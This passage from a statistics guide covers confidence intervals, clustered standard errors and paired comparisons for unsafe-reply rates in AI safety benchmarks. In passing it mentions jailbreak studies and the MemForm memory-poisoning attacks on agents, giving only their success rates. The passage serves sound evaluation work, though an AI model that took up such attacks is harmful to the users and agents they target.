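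Methods designed for one-sided use don't solve this. Liu and Kott prefer their own interval and one by Brown's co-author Tony Cai. Both correct for the skewness of the binomial distribution and have coverage close to nominal at most rates. For zero in 200, however, Cai's formula gives an upper bound of 1.01% and theirs gives 1.07%. A model with a true rate just above Cai's bound would produce no unsafe verdicts in 13% of studies of this size, compared with 12% for Liu and Kott's bound. The R package ratesci's documentation page *1: Single rate* recommends a skewness-corrected version of Wilson's method that on average divides its misses evenly between the two sides. This is useful for routine reporting but guarantees nothing at a particular rate.

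Brown and colleagues explain why a good two-sided method can be a mediocre one-sided method. Wilson's two-sided interval misses too often on one side and too seldom on the other. These errors largely cancel in the interval's total miss rate, but they can't cancel in a one-sided bound, which has only one of them.

SciPy calculates the exact one-sided bound when the alternative hypothesis is `"less"`:

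```python
from scipy.stats import binomtest

result = binomtest(k=0, n=200, alternative="less")
ci = result.proportion_ci(confidence_level=0.95, method="exact")
print(ci.high)   # about 0.01487
```

### Planning the number of trials

The same equation gives the number of trials an evaluator needs. Supporting a claim that the unsafe rate is below 1% requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299. Wilson's one-sided bound would require only 268 trials, but a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would then have a 6.8% chance of passing.

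Requiring zero unsafe verdicts also fails many models that meet the 1% limit. Allowing one or two makes the test fairer to these models but requires more trials. n must be large enough that a model with a true rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of producing no more than the allowed number of unsafe verdicts.

| Unsafe verdicts allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
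|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A model with half the permitted rate would fail each of the three tests more often than not. The evaluator should therefore consider the model's likely rate as well as the rate it must not exceed. The number of trials required is roughly inversely proportional to the limit. With no unsafe verdicts allowed, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 trials.

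The evaluator must fix the number of trials and the allowed number of unsafe verdicts before the run. Suppose a developer runs 299 trials, sees one unsafe verdict, and adds another 174 to reach the 473 in the second row. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% can now pass at either stage. It has a 5.0% chance of passing the first stage, and a 2.6% chance of failing the first with one unsafe verdict and then passing the second. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, although each row of the table allows only 5%.

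### The case for exact intervals

Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should cover the true rate *at least* 95% of the time or *about* 95% of the time. Agresti and Coull prefer "about" for most applications because practitioners think of average performance over many problems. Brown and colleagues agree and call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the analyst needs a strict guarantee. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, where Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform similarly, they recommend Agresti–Coull because its formula is simple. That simplicity matters little to an evaluator who uses software, and the Agresti–Coull interval is noticeably wider for rare events. In a published comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, Agresti and Coull say they would use Wilson in practice and keep their own interval for teaching.

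Other statisticians who commented on the paper defended the guarantee. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the stated level is a much less serious fault than coverage below it. They also pointed to another exact interval, Blyth–Still–Casella, which has coverage of at least 95% at every rate but is less conservative than Clopper–Pearson. In their comparison for samples of 25, it was shorter on average than Wilson's interval at true rates below 10%, where most unsafe rates lie.

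In reply, Brown and colleagues said that exact intervals can be 8% to 10% longer than Wilson's or Jeffreys' at some rates, and that strict coverage guarantees are seldom fully justified because most statistical models are only approximately true. That objection applies to safety benchmarks, where related prompts and scorer errors can violate the binomial model's assumptions whichever interval the evaluator uses. But an exact interval at least adds no error of its own, and the extra width is a small drawback when the claim is that a model is below a safety limit. Exact intervals also remain common in applied work, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), even though methodologists have often judged them too conservative.

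### The case for Bayesian intervals

With a credible interval, decision-makers can say how probable it is that the true unsafe rate lies in a given range, which a confidence interval doesn't allow. A credible interval can also include evidence from earlier runs. For example, an earlier version of a model might have given two unsafe replies in 1,000 comparable trials, and the new version none in 200. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper credible bound is 0.52% using both sets of trials and 1.48% using only the new ones. The lower figure assumes that the two versions have the same unsafe rate, which is often what the new test is meant to check, so a cautious analyst would give the old trials less weight.

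The choice of prior matters most when there are few events. For zero unsafe outputs in 200 trials, the uniform prior gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.48%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.95% from the same data. Only the second would satisfy a 1% limit. Brown and colleagues consider the upper end of the two-sided Jeffreys interval too small when the count is zero. Their modified version replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson value, which raises it from 1.25% to 1.83% for 200 trials. Anyone who reports a Bayesian bound on a rare event should therefore choose the prior before the run and also show the result under at least one other prior.

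### A rule for choosing

Wilson's method is a sound default for a two-sided interval on an unsafe rate, even when the count of unsafe outputs is zero. If the count is one, two or three, the lower end may be slightly too high, so Clopper–Pearson or an adjusted version of Wilson's interval is a better choice for an evaluator who wants to emphasise that end.

An analyst who wants to claim that the rate is at most some value should use the exact one-sided bound and fix the confidence level and number of trials in advance. Exact intervals are also the right choice when a regulation or contract requires coverage of at least 95%. A Bayesian interval is worth the extra explanation when the analyst has relevant earlier evidence and can defend the weight given to it. The Wald interval is unsuitable for rare events.

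## Counting independent trials when prompts are related or repeated

Evaluators often send each item several times, or write many variants of one request, because new ideas for items are scarce. These trials are not independent, so the evaluator can't use their total as n in Wilson's formula.

Suppose that the evaluator in the earlier example sends each of the 200 harmful requests five times, with a different seed each time, and gets 30 unsafe verdicts in 1,000 trials. The unsafe rate is again 3%. With n = 1,000, Wilson's formula gives 2.1% to 4.3%, compared with 1.4% to 6.4% for six in 200. Only about a third of that narrowing is real if the unsafe verdicts are spread over the requests like this:

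| Unsafe verdicts in five trials | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 188 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Twelve requests produced all 30 unsafe verdicts, and two of them produced ten.

### Two target rates and their standard errors

The right calculation depends on whether the evaluator wants NIST's rate for exactly these 200 requests or its rate for the wider population. With repeats, the evaluator can calculate an interval for either rate.

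For the fixed set, only the randomness in the replies matters. Let N be the number of items, k the number of trials of each, and p̂ᵢ the observed share of unsafe verdicts for item i. The estimated variance of the overall rate is

(1/N²) × sum of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(k − 1)

A request with one or four unsafe verdicts adds 0.04 to the sum, one with two or three adds 0.06, and the rest add nothing. The sum is 0.46, so the variance is 0.46/40,000 and the standard error is 0.34 percentage points.

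For the wider population, the choice of requests matters too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the repeats of each item and calculating the standard error from those averages. The variance is then

(1/N) × sum of (p̂ᵢ − p̂)²/(N − 1)

where p̂ is the overall rate. In the example this is 0.02/200, and the standard error is 1.00 points. Pooling all 1,000 verdicts gives 0.54 points, which is too large for the fixed set and too small for the population.

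The fixed-set rate suits a regression check, which tests whether a new build behaves differently on the same prompts. NIST observes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly across the wider population. A claim about how a model handles harmful requests in general needs the calculation for the wider population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) argues that most evaluations need this calculation, because people care more about the underlying ability than the particular questions.

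### Items that nobody drew at random

Miller assumes that the items are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. Benchmark authors usually write items, collect them from the web or keep the ones that experts find interesting instead, so a sceptic could argue that only the fixed-set interval has a clear meaning.

The fixed-set interval is easier to defend, but it doesn't support the claims people usually make from benchmarks. A reader who learns that a model complied with 3% of 200 requests will expect something similar for request 201, and the fixed-set interval leaves out the uncertainty in extending the result to new requests. For curated test sets, the wider interval can be read more modestly, as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the specific items included. In the example, the same writers might easily have produced eight or sixteen troublesome requests instead of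 twelve.

No interval corrects for biased selection. If a benchmark includes only requests that had worked against an older model, the unsafe rate may be far from the rate for harmful requests in general, and adding items chosen in the same way won't bring it closer. The evaluator should therefore say how the items were chosen and limit the claim to items chosen in a similar way.

Sometimes the evaluator samples from a real, finite population, such as by drawing 200 request templates from a library of 250, and wants the rate for the whole library. Survey statisticians then multiply the between-template part of the variance by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates drawn and T the number available. This factor is 0.2 in the example, 1 if the library is effectively infinite, and 0 if the evaluator uses the whole library, which gives the fixed-set calculation. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources,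 Not Just How Many Problems*, found that without this correction, predictions of the variation in scores on two benchmarks were off by 13% to 35%.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

Repeats of one item are independent once its risk pᵢ is known. But the evaluator doesn't know pᵢ, and one unsafe reply is evidence that pᵢ is high. Across the benchmark, verdicts on the same item therefore tend to agree. Verdicts on variants of one template tend to agree for a similar reason. A model that refuses to write a phishing email in the name of one bank will probably refuse when the request names another.

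The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. For repeats of an item, it equals the share of the total variance that lies between items:

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / θ(1 − θ)

where θ is the population's unsafe rate. If 3% of requests always draw an unsafe reply and the others never do, ρ is 1. If every request has the same 3% chance, ρ is 0. With θ = 3% and ρ = 0.6, a request that has just drawn an unsafe reply has a 61% chance of drawing another on the next trial.

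The correlation determines how much precision the repeats add. The variance of a sum of m verdicts from one cluster consists of m variances, each equal to θ(1 − θ), and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρθ(1 − θ). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

[θ(1 − θ)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for m independent trials. The second is the *design effect*, which Qiu traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

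A standard estimate of ρ compares two mean squares. The between-item mean square is k times the variance of the item averages, or 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 in the example. The within-item mean square is the average sample variance of the five verdicts on each item, which is 0.0115. The estimate is

(0.1 − 0.0115) / (0.1 + 4 × 0.0115) = 0.61

or about 0.6. With ρ = 0.6 and five trials per item, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 1,000/3.4, or 294. The evaluator enters n = 294 and x = 0.03 × 294 = 8.8 in Wilson's formula, which doesn't require x to be a whole number. The 95% interval is 1.6% to 5.6%.

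Five repeats of 200 requests therefore count as 294 independent trials. Ten repeats would count as 313, and more repeats could never raise the count above N/ρ, or 333.

Dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by the square of the fixed-set standard error, 0.34 percentage points, gives an effective sample size of about 2,530. The Wilson interval at that size is 2.4% to 3.7%. The effective size exceeds the number of trials because the choice of requests adds no variance when the set is fixed.

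Estimates of ρ are imprecise when unsafe verdicts are rare. In the example, all the evidence about agreement comes from the twelve requests that drew an unsafe reply. An evaluator who doesn't trust the estimate can assume the worst case, ρ = 1, which makes the effective size equal to the number of items. The interval is then 1.4% to 6.4%, only slightly wider than with ρ = 0.6. Treating repeats as independent, as Monteuuis and colleagues do with their 5,000 prompt-seed pairs, is a much larger error and makes the interval too narrow.

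Tasks with similar average scores can have different values of ρ. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table question than on each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. Repeats would therefore add less precision on the table task.

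### Clustered standard errors

The design effect in its simple form assumes clusters of equal size. Miller's *clustered standard error* also works for unequal ones and doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ. It starts with the ordinary standard error, SE, and adds the agreement within clusters:

√(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different trials in the same cluster, s̄ is the average of all n scores, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. When two scores in a cluster are both above the average or both below it, the product of their deviations from the average is positive, which increases the standard error. If the trials in each cluster are unrelated, these products tend to cancel.

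Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28 between translations.

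The cluster should be the largest group of trials that share a source. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 basic requests, rewords each in ten ways and sends every version five times. Clustering by basic request accounts for both the rewordings and the repeats, whereas clustering by version treats the ten rewordings of a request as independent.

Mixed models, another option, give each item its own level of risk, drawn from a distribution that the software estimates along with the overall rate. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one with a separate intercept for each prompt, in a study that includes the safety benchmarks BBQ and SafetyBench. In NIST's comparison, mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population than simple averages did, but required more assumptions about the data. For a rare behaviour, the analyst must also average the fitted risks over the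 distribution of items. The model's central intercept gives the risk of a typical item, which can be far below the average when a few items cause most of the unsafe replies.

### Using a cluster label in Inspect

When given a cluster label, which is the name of a field in each item's metadata, Inspect's `ci_wilson()` metric combines Wilson's formula with a clustered standard error (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.scorer*). The function calculates an effective sample size by dividing p̂(1 − p̂) by the clustered variance, and caps the result at the actual number of scores. To allow for error in the variance estimate, it also replaces z with a slightly larger value from Student's t distribution, with degrees of freedom one less than the number of clusters. The documentation cites Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), who used simulated surveys to test seven alternatives to the Wald interval with an effective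 sample size in place of n.

Because AISI's software averages repeats by default, `ci_wilson()` receives only 200 averages and can't use an effective size above 200. In the example it gives 1.4% to 6.4%, the worst-case interval. To use the repeats fully, the evaluator must turn off the averaging and supply a cluster label:

```python
Task(
    dataset=dataset,          # metadata for each item includes "item_id"
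    solver=generate(),
    scorer=unsafe_reply(),    # 1 = unsafe, 0 = safe
    epochs=Epochs(5, []),     # five repeats, no averaging
    metrics=[mean(), ci_wilson(cluster="item_id")],
)
```

The interval is now 1.6% to 5.7%. The upper end differs from the earlier 5.6% because of the t value and the rounding of ρ to 0.6 above. Turning off the averaging without supplying the label gives a misleading interval of 2.1% to 4.3%.

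When every verdict is safe, the clustered variance is zero, and `ci_wilson()` uses the unadjusted number of scores. For no unsafe verdicts in 1,000 trials of 200 requests, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.4%, as if the trials were independent. If ρ could be as high as 1, the data support only the limit for 200 independent trials, 1.9%. When the count is zero, the evaluator should therefore enter the number of items (here, 200) as n for both the Wilson interval and the exact one-sided bound.

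R users can try `clusterpci`, which CRAN describes as a score interval for a proportion from clustered data. It takes the number of events and the number of trials in each cluster.

Other ways of combining repeats measure different quantities. In the example, the average is 3%, but only five of the 200 requests (2.5%) drew an unsafe reply in most of their trials, and twelve (6%) drew at least one. The 6% figure may be more relevant if an attacker can retry. It rests on one yes-or-no result per request, so the ordinary Wilson interval with n = 200 applies and runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. However, 6% is the rate for five attempts, so it isn't comparable with a rate for one.

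### Small samples and few clusters

Clustered standard errors are estimates, and a small study may not contain enough clusters to estimate them well. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by adding clusters to their simulation, so that each model's success rate varied from one group of questions to the next. In small samples, the textbook interval had coverage below its nominal level with both the ordinary and the clustered standard error. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals that treated the questions as independent also had coverage that was too low.

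Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached nominal coverage at every sample size. It draws many pairs of values, one for the overall rate and one for how closely the cluster rates follow it, and weights each pair by how well it fits the number of successes in each cluster. The ends of the interval are percentiles of the weighted overall rates.

The Bayesian model again had an advantage because its priors matched the simulation. Clustering was also strong, with an average ρ of about 0.6. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test a Wilson interval with an effective sample size, so the study doesn't show how well `ci_wilson()` performs with a cluster label. Despite these limits, the finding that the textbook interval fails in small samples still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the Bayesian model assumes.

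Another approach is the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole items instead of single verdicts. Each resample contains N items drawn with replacement, each with all its repeats, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resampled rates. In Indeed's simulations with 100 to 400 items and five repeats of each, its coverage was between 94.8% and 95.8%. Also resampling the repeats within each chosen item counts the randomness in the replies twice, and it raised coverage to about 99%.

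Indeed's simulated model was right 70% of the time, with a ρ of only 0.025, so those results don't show how the bootstrap behaves when unsafe replies are rare. If a study has no unsafe verdicts, every resample gives a rate of zero. The bootstrap also needs many clusters. With two clusters, a resample can only contain the first one twice, the second one twice, or one of each, and with only one, every resample is identical to the original study.

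### A hundred problems from ten templates

Qiu measured how much precision a benchmark loses when its problems come from few sources. The main experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each grade-school maths problem from a template. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted each problem 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with 16 attempts per problem, varying the number of templates but keeping the mix of difficulty the same. The table shows how much the average success rate varied between sets, and how often nominal 95% intervals contained the full pool's success rate.

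| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, problems treated as independent | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the standard deviation of the score more than tripled. The 99% coverage in the first row exceeds the nominal level partly because those sets used a large share of the available templates, which makes scores vary less than the ordinary formula assumes.

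Templates accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in success between problems, so testing another problem from the same template added little information. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects, the project accounted for only about 3% of the variance in a typical submission's results. But even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from all 500, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

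When an evaluation has too few sources to measure the variation between them, Qiu estimates ρ from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For GSM-Symbolic, the estimate came from a pilot on problems derived from 15 other questions. With ρ = 0.74 and ten problems per template, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. This raised coverage for the average success rate to between 93% and 98% on the sets with repeated templates. On SWE-bench, the method's coverage was 94% to 95%, while the cluster bootstrap's was 53% with two projects and 0% with one.

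The correction failed when the measure was the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions it included. Enlarging the pilot to 24 questions raised coverage only to 88% and 82%, respectively. Qiu advises labelling intervals for such measures as uncalibrated. This is relevant to safety evaluations because studies of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, often count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works.

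A pilot can also mislead if it shares sources with the main evaluation. Qiu first split the templates within each difficulty level, but templates at different levels came from the same original questions, and about 30 of these questions ended up on both sides of the split. Splitting by original question left the results for average success unchanged and made those for 16 attempts worse.

The cluster label must also identify a group that could have been different in another draw. When Qiu treated combinations of subject and difficulty as clusters on MATH-500, the design effect predicted the variation in scores fairly well, but that variation came from changes in the mix of subjects and levels. It stopped being a problem once Qiu held the mix constant. Likewise, if a safety benchmark has fixed quotas of fraud, weapons and self-harm requests, those categories are part of the design, and the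 clusters are the templates or scenarios within them.

All three are capability benchmarks, and the GSM-Symbolic results come from a single small model. The design effect is calculated the same way for unsafe rates, but the values of ρ from these benchmarks do not apply. Qiu found that ρ varied considerably even between submissions to SWE-bench. Safety training could also make a model's verdicts on related requests either more or less alike. An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier models' results on the same safety benchmark, but should check it against the new model's results.

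### New items or more repeats

With N items and k repeats of each, the variance of the unsafe rate across the wider population is

[θ(1 − θ)/N] × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding repeats shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/k term, while adding items shrinks the whole expression. So for a fixed number of trials, new items are at least as good as repeats, and usually much better. The next table shows four ways to divide 1,000 trials between items and repeats, for an observed rate of 3% and ρ = 0.6.

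| Items × repeats | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| 500 × 2 | 625 | 1.9% to 4.7% |
| 200 × 5 | 294 | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| 100 × 10 | 156 | 1.3% to 7.0% |

Items can cost much more than trials, especially if an expert has to write each one or an engineer has to build a simulated network for it. Minimising the variance for a given total cost gives the best number of repeats:

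k = √[(cost of a new item / cost of a trial) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a new item costs $20 and a trial $0.50, the first ratio is 40, and with ρ = 0.6 the best k is about five. If items cost no more than trials, the formula gives a k below one, so the evaluator should run each item once.

Indeed recommends starting with three or five repeats, partly because repeats are needed to estimate ρ. Such a pilot is worthwhile because ρ can vary widely. In Indeed's data on the difference between two prompting styles on a set of exam questions, estimates of ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89, depending on the model and subject. The formula predicts that five repeats narrow the interval by about 55% when ρ is near 0 and by about 5% when it is 0.89.

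Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness in the replies, but Miller advises against using it to avoid repeats unless the evaluator wants the rate at that temperature. If a model answers a request with just yes or no, and normally has a 30% chance of an unsafe yes, it always answers no at temperature zero, so the risk doesn't appear in the results. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread success rates, setting the temperature to zero also triples the variance between items, which repeats can't reduce.

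When a judge model gives the verdicts, part of the error can be common to every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates one such component, a particular judge model's tendency to favour or penalise a particular target model. Only adding more judge models reduces this component; new items and repeats do not.

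## Reporting intervals for every category, total and comparison

A benchmark result usually contains many rates: a total, a rate for each category of request, and often a comparison between two models. Each rate comes from its own counts and needs its own interval. Suppose that the 200 requests in the earlier example fall into ten categories of 20, and that one of the six unsafe replies was to a fraud request. Two rows of the results table would then look like this:

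| Group | Unsafe | Scored trials | Rate | Interval | Method | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 6 | 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% | Wilson | 95% |
| Fraud requests | 1 | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9% to 23.6% | Wilson | 95% |

The fraud interval is about 4.5 times as wide as the interval for the total. A category with no unsafe replies out of 20 could still have a true rate as high as 16.1%, the upper end of its interval. The table should include the counts so that readers can calculate an exact bound or use another confidence level. If the method and confidence level are the same in every row, they can go in the caption.

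### Attempts without a verdict

Only attempts with a verdict count in the denominator, but a verdict can be missing for different reasons. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes two. If the scoring code crashes or a call to a provider fails, Inspect records an error and the scorer produces no score. If a judge model answers but the scorer can't find a grade in its answer, the result is an "unscored" value, which the metrics leave out.

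The four samples in the documentation's example are a correct answer, an incorrect answer, a scoring error and an unreadable grade. The accuracy is 1/2. The summary counts include two scored samples and one unscored sample. The scoring error appears only in that sample's record, so an evaluator who relies on the summary counts would miss it.

Suppose the evaluator in the example made 214 attempts, of which 200 ended in a verdict and six were unsafe. The published rate is 6/200, or 3%. If the other 14 were all safe, the rate among all attempts would be 6/214, or 2.8%. If they were all unsafe, it would be 20/214, or 9.3%. The Wilson interval for 6/200 doesn't account for the missing verdicts. The intervals for the two extremes are 1.3% to 6.0% and 6.1% to 14.0%, so without assumptions about the missing verdicts, the data support only a range from 1.3% to 14.0%.

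The upper extreme is unlikely, but the missing replies may well differ from the others. For example, a judge model could refuse to grade the most harmful ones. Reading the 14 traces by hand would remove most of the doubt. At a minimum, the results table needs a column for the number of attempts.

Inspect's text-extraction scorers mark a target model's reply as incorrect, with a value of 0, if it is in the wrong format. That makes sense for an exam question, but on a safety benchmark where 1 means unsafe, a garbled reply would count as safe. Some scorers also give detected refusals a label that becomes 0 by default, so if 1 means safe instead, a refusal would count as unsafe. The evaluator should test the scorer on a garbled reply and a refusal before the run.

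The default averaging over repeats can hide missing verdicts, because an item with one verdict and one missing verdict counts as one scored sample and no unscored ones. Missing verdicts therefore have to be counted from the scores of the individual repeats. Retries can also bias the rate, because Inspect's retry setting can rerun the whole sample, including the target model's reply. If a simulated computer tends to crash when an agent does something destructive, retries will replace unsafe trials with safer ones.

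Some benchmarks exclude trials on purpose. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested attacks that manipulate how an AI agent forms its long-term memory. It counted an attack only on queries that the agent answered correctly both with no memory and with clean memory. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering in free text, the attacks' average success rate was 65.0%. The rate fell to 37.2% when the same successes were divided by all queries for which the correct and poisoned answers differ. For Qwen3.8-Flash, it fell from 61.9% to 42.1%, so Qwen3.8-Flash had the lower rate under the first measure and the higher rate under the second.

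The first measure shows how often an attack corrupts behaviour that was otherwise correct. The second also depends on how often the model was correct to begin with. Both are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer.

### Pooled and averaged rates

Two common ways to combine categories into a total are to pool all the requests and to average the category rates. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 5 of 100 fraud requests and 4 of 20 weapons requests. The pooled rate is 9/120, or 7.5%, while the average of the two category rates, 5% and 20%, is 12.5%. The pooled rate reflects the benchmark's mix of requests, whereas the average gives both categories equal weight. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of request occurs in real use can choose weights to match. AISI's `grouped()` metric pools all samples by default and averages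 the category values only with the setting `all="groups"`.

Wilson's formula suits the pooled rate because that rate is a count divided by a number of trials. For nine in 120 trials, the interval is 4.0% to 13.6%. It is slightly too wide if the benchmark has a fixed number of requests in each category, because the mix of categories then can't vary from study to study.

The average has no such count behind it. Entering 12.5% of 120, or 15 unsafe replies, would give an interval of 7.7% to 19.6%, which is too narrow because it ignores how little the 20 weapons requests reveal. The right standard error adds up the variances of the separate categories. For m equally weighted categories, with observed rates p̂ⱼ and nⱼ trials in each, it is

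(1/m) × √(sum of p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ)/nⱼ)

In the example, the standard error is ½ × √(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/20), or 4.6 percentage points. The weapons category contributes 94% of the variance. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 3.5% to 21.5%.

Like the Wald interval, this one leaves out the uncertainty in a category with no unsafe replies. *Approximate confidence intervals for a linear combination of binomial proportions* lists several alternatives, including the Newcombe–Zou method, which builds the interval from the Wilson interval of each category. To find how far the lower end lies below the weighted total, the method takes the distance from each category's observed rate to its Wilson lower end, multiplies it by the category's weight, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. The upper end is found the same way, using the distances to the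 Wilson upper ends. Here the interval is 6.4% to 23.7%. Decrouez and Robinson (2012), in *Confidence Intervals for the Weighted Sum of Two Independent Binomial Proportions*, compare seven methods for two categories.

### Graded scores and several attempts

Some judge models rate a reply on a scale instead of labeling it safe or unsafe. The average of such ratings isn't a proportion, so Wilson's formula doesn't apply. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the spread of the scores and points out that the binomial formula usually gives too large a standard error for fractional scores. For example, if 90 replies have a harm score of 0 and ten have 0.5, the average is 0.05. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.022, but the spread of the scores gives 0.015.

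The evaluator can compute an interval with Student's t distribution or a bootstrap over items, both of which `ci()` offers. Neither works when every score is the same. The evaluator can instead choose a cut-off before the run, such as "0.5 or more is unsafe", and report the share of replies at or above it with a Wilson interval. This loses some detail but gives a rate that is easier to interpret.

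Measures of the form "at least one unsafe reply in k attempts" need a similar distinction. If each item has exactly k attempts, Wilson's formula applies with the number of items as n. With more than k attempts per item, the usual estimate for an item with c unsafe replies in r attempts is

1 − C(r − c, k)/C(r, k)

This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include an unsafe reply. It can be a fraction, so the evaluator should treat it as a graded score. In the earlier example, with 200 requests tried five times each, the estimate for two attempts averages 4.2%. The standard error across requests is 1.3 percentage points, and the t interval is 1.7% to 6.6%.

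In Inspect, if a score of 1 means unsafe, the `pass_at_k` reducer estimates the probability that at least one of k attempts is unsafe. If 1 means safe, the same estimate is 1 minus `pass_k`, the probability that all k attempts are safe.

### The difference between two systems

Suppose system A gives 6 unsafe replies to 200 requests and system B gives 18 to a different random sample of 200. The Wilson intervals are 1.4% to 6.4% for A and 5.8% to 13.8% for B. The observed difference of six percentage points needs its own interval, because many readers would conclude from the overlap between these two that the systems might be equally safe.

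Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. Let p̂₁ be the rate for system B, with an interval from l₁ to u₁, and p̂₂ the rate for system A, with an interval from l₂ to u₂. The ends of the interval for the difference are

lower end = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √[(p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²]

upper end = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √[(u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²]

In the example, the lower end of B's interval is 3.2 points below its rate, and the upper end of A's is 3.4 points above its own. The two intervals overlap because these distances add up to 6.6 points, more than the observed difference. But chance is unlikely to push both rates that far in opposite directions. The square root of the sum of the squared distances is 4.7 points, which puts the lower end of the interval for the difference at 1.3 points. The upper end is 11.0 points, so the interval excludes zero.

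With the `wilson` function from the earlier section, the calculation is short:

```python
def newcombe(x1, n1, x2, n2, level=0.95):
    p1, p2 = x1 / n1, x2 / n2
    l1, u1 = wilson(x1, n1, level)
    l2, u2 = wilson(x2, n2, level)
    d = p1 - p2
    return (d - sqrt((p1 - l1)**2 + (u2 - p2)**2),
            d + sqrt((u1 - p1)**2 + (p2 - l2)**2))

newcombe(18, 200, 6, 200)   # about 0.013 and 0.110
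```

According to NCSS's *Two Proportions*, the manual of a statistics program, Newcombe compared eleven methods of calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two proportions in 1998 and recommended one based on the Wilson score interval. PSIAIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* describes the Wald interval for this difference as "not recommended".

The same method applies to the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview tested on AISI's simulated network. The older checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts and the newer one in six of ten. The interval for the improvement runs from −12 to 60 percentage points, which includes zero, so those attempts alone can't show that the newer checkpoint is better at the task.

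### Two systems on the same items

Evaluators usually give both systems the same items. The results are then not independent, since a request that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. A paired analysis uses this agreement. For 200 shared requests, the results might be:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 180 | 14 |
| **A unsafe** | 2 | 4 |

The totals are still 6 and 18. *McNemar's test* uses only the 16 requests on which the systems differ. If the systems were equally safe, each of these requests would be as likely to go against A as against B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would be 0.4%. A standard test that treats the samples as independent gives 1.2%.

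Newcombe also published an interval for paired data. It reduces the combined distance according to the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, and for this table it runs from 2.1 to 10.6 points. The R function *ci.prop.diff* uses his interval for independent samples by default, and its documentation cites both papers.

The two rates alone aren't enough for a paired analysis. If all six of A's failures were among B's 18, McNemar's test would give a probability of 0.05%. If the systems shared no failures, it would give 2.3%. The evaluator should therefore publish the two-by-two table or the verdict on each item.

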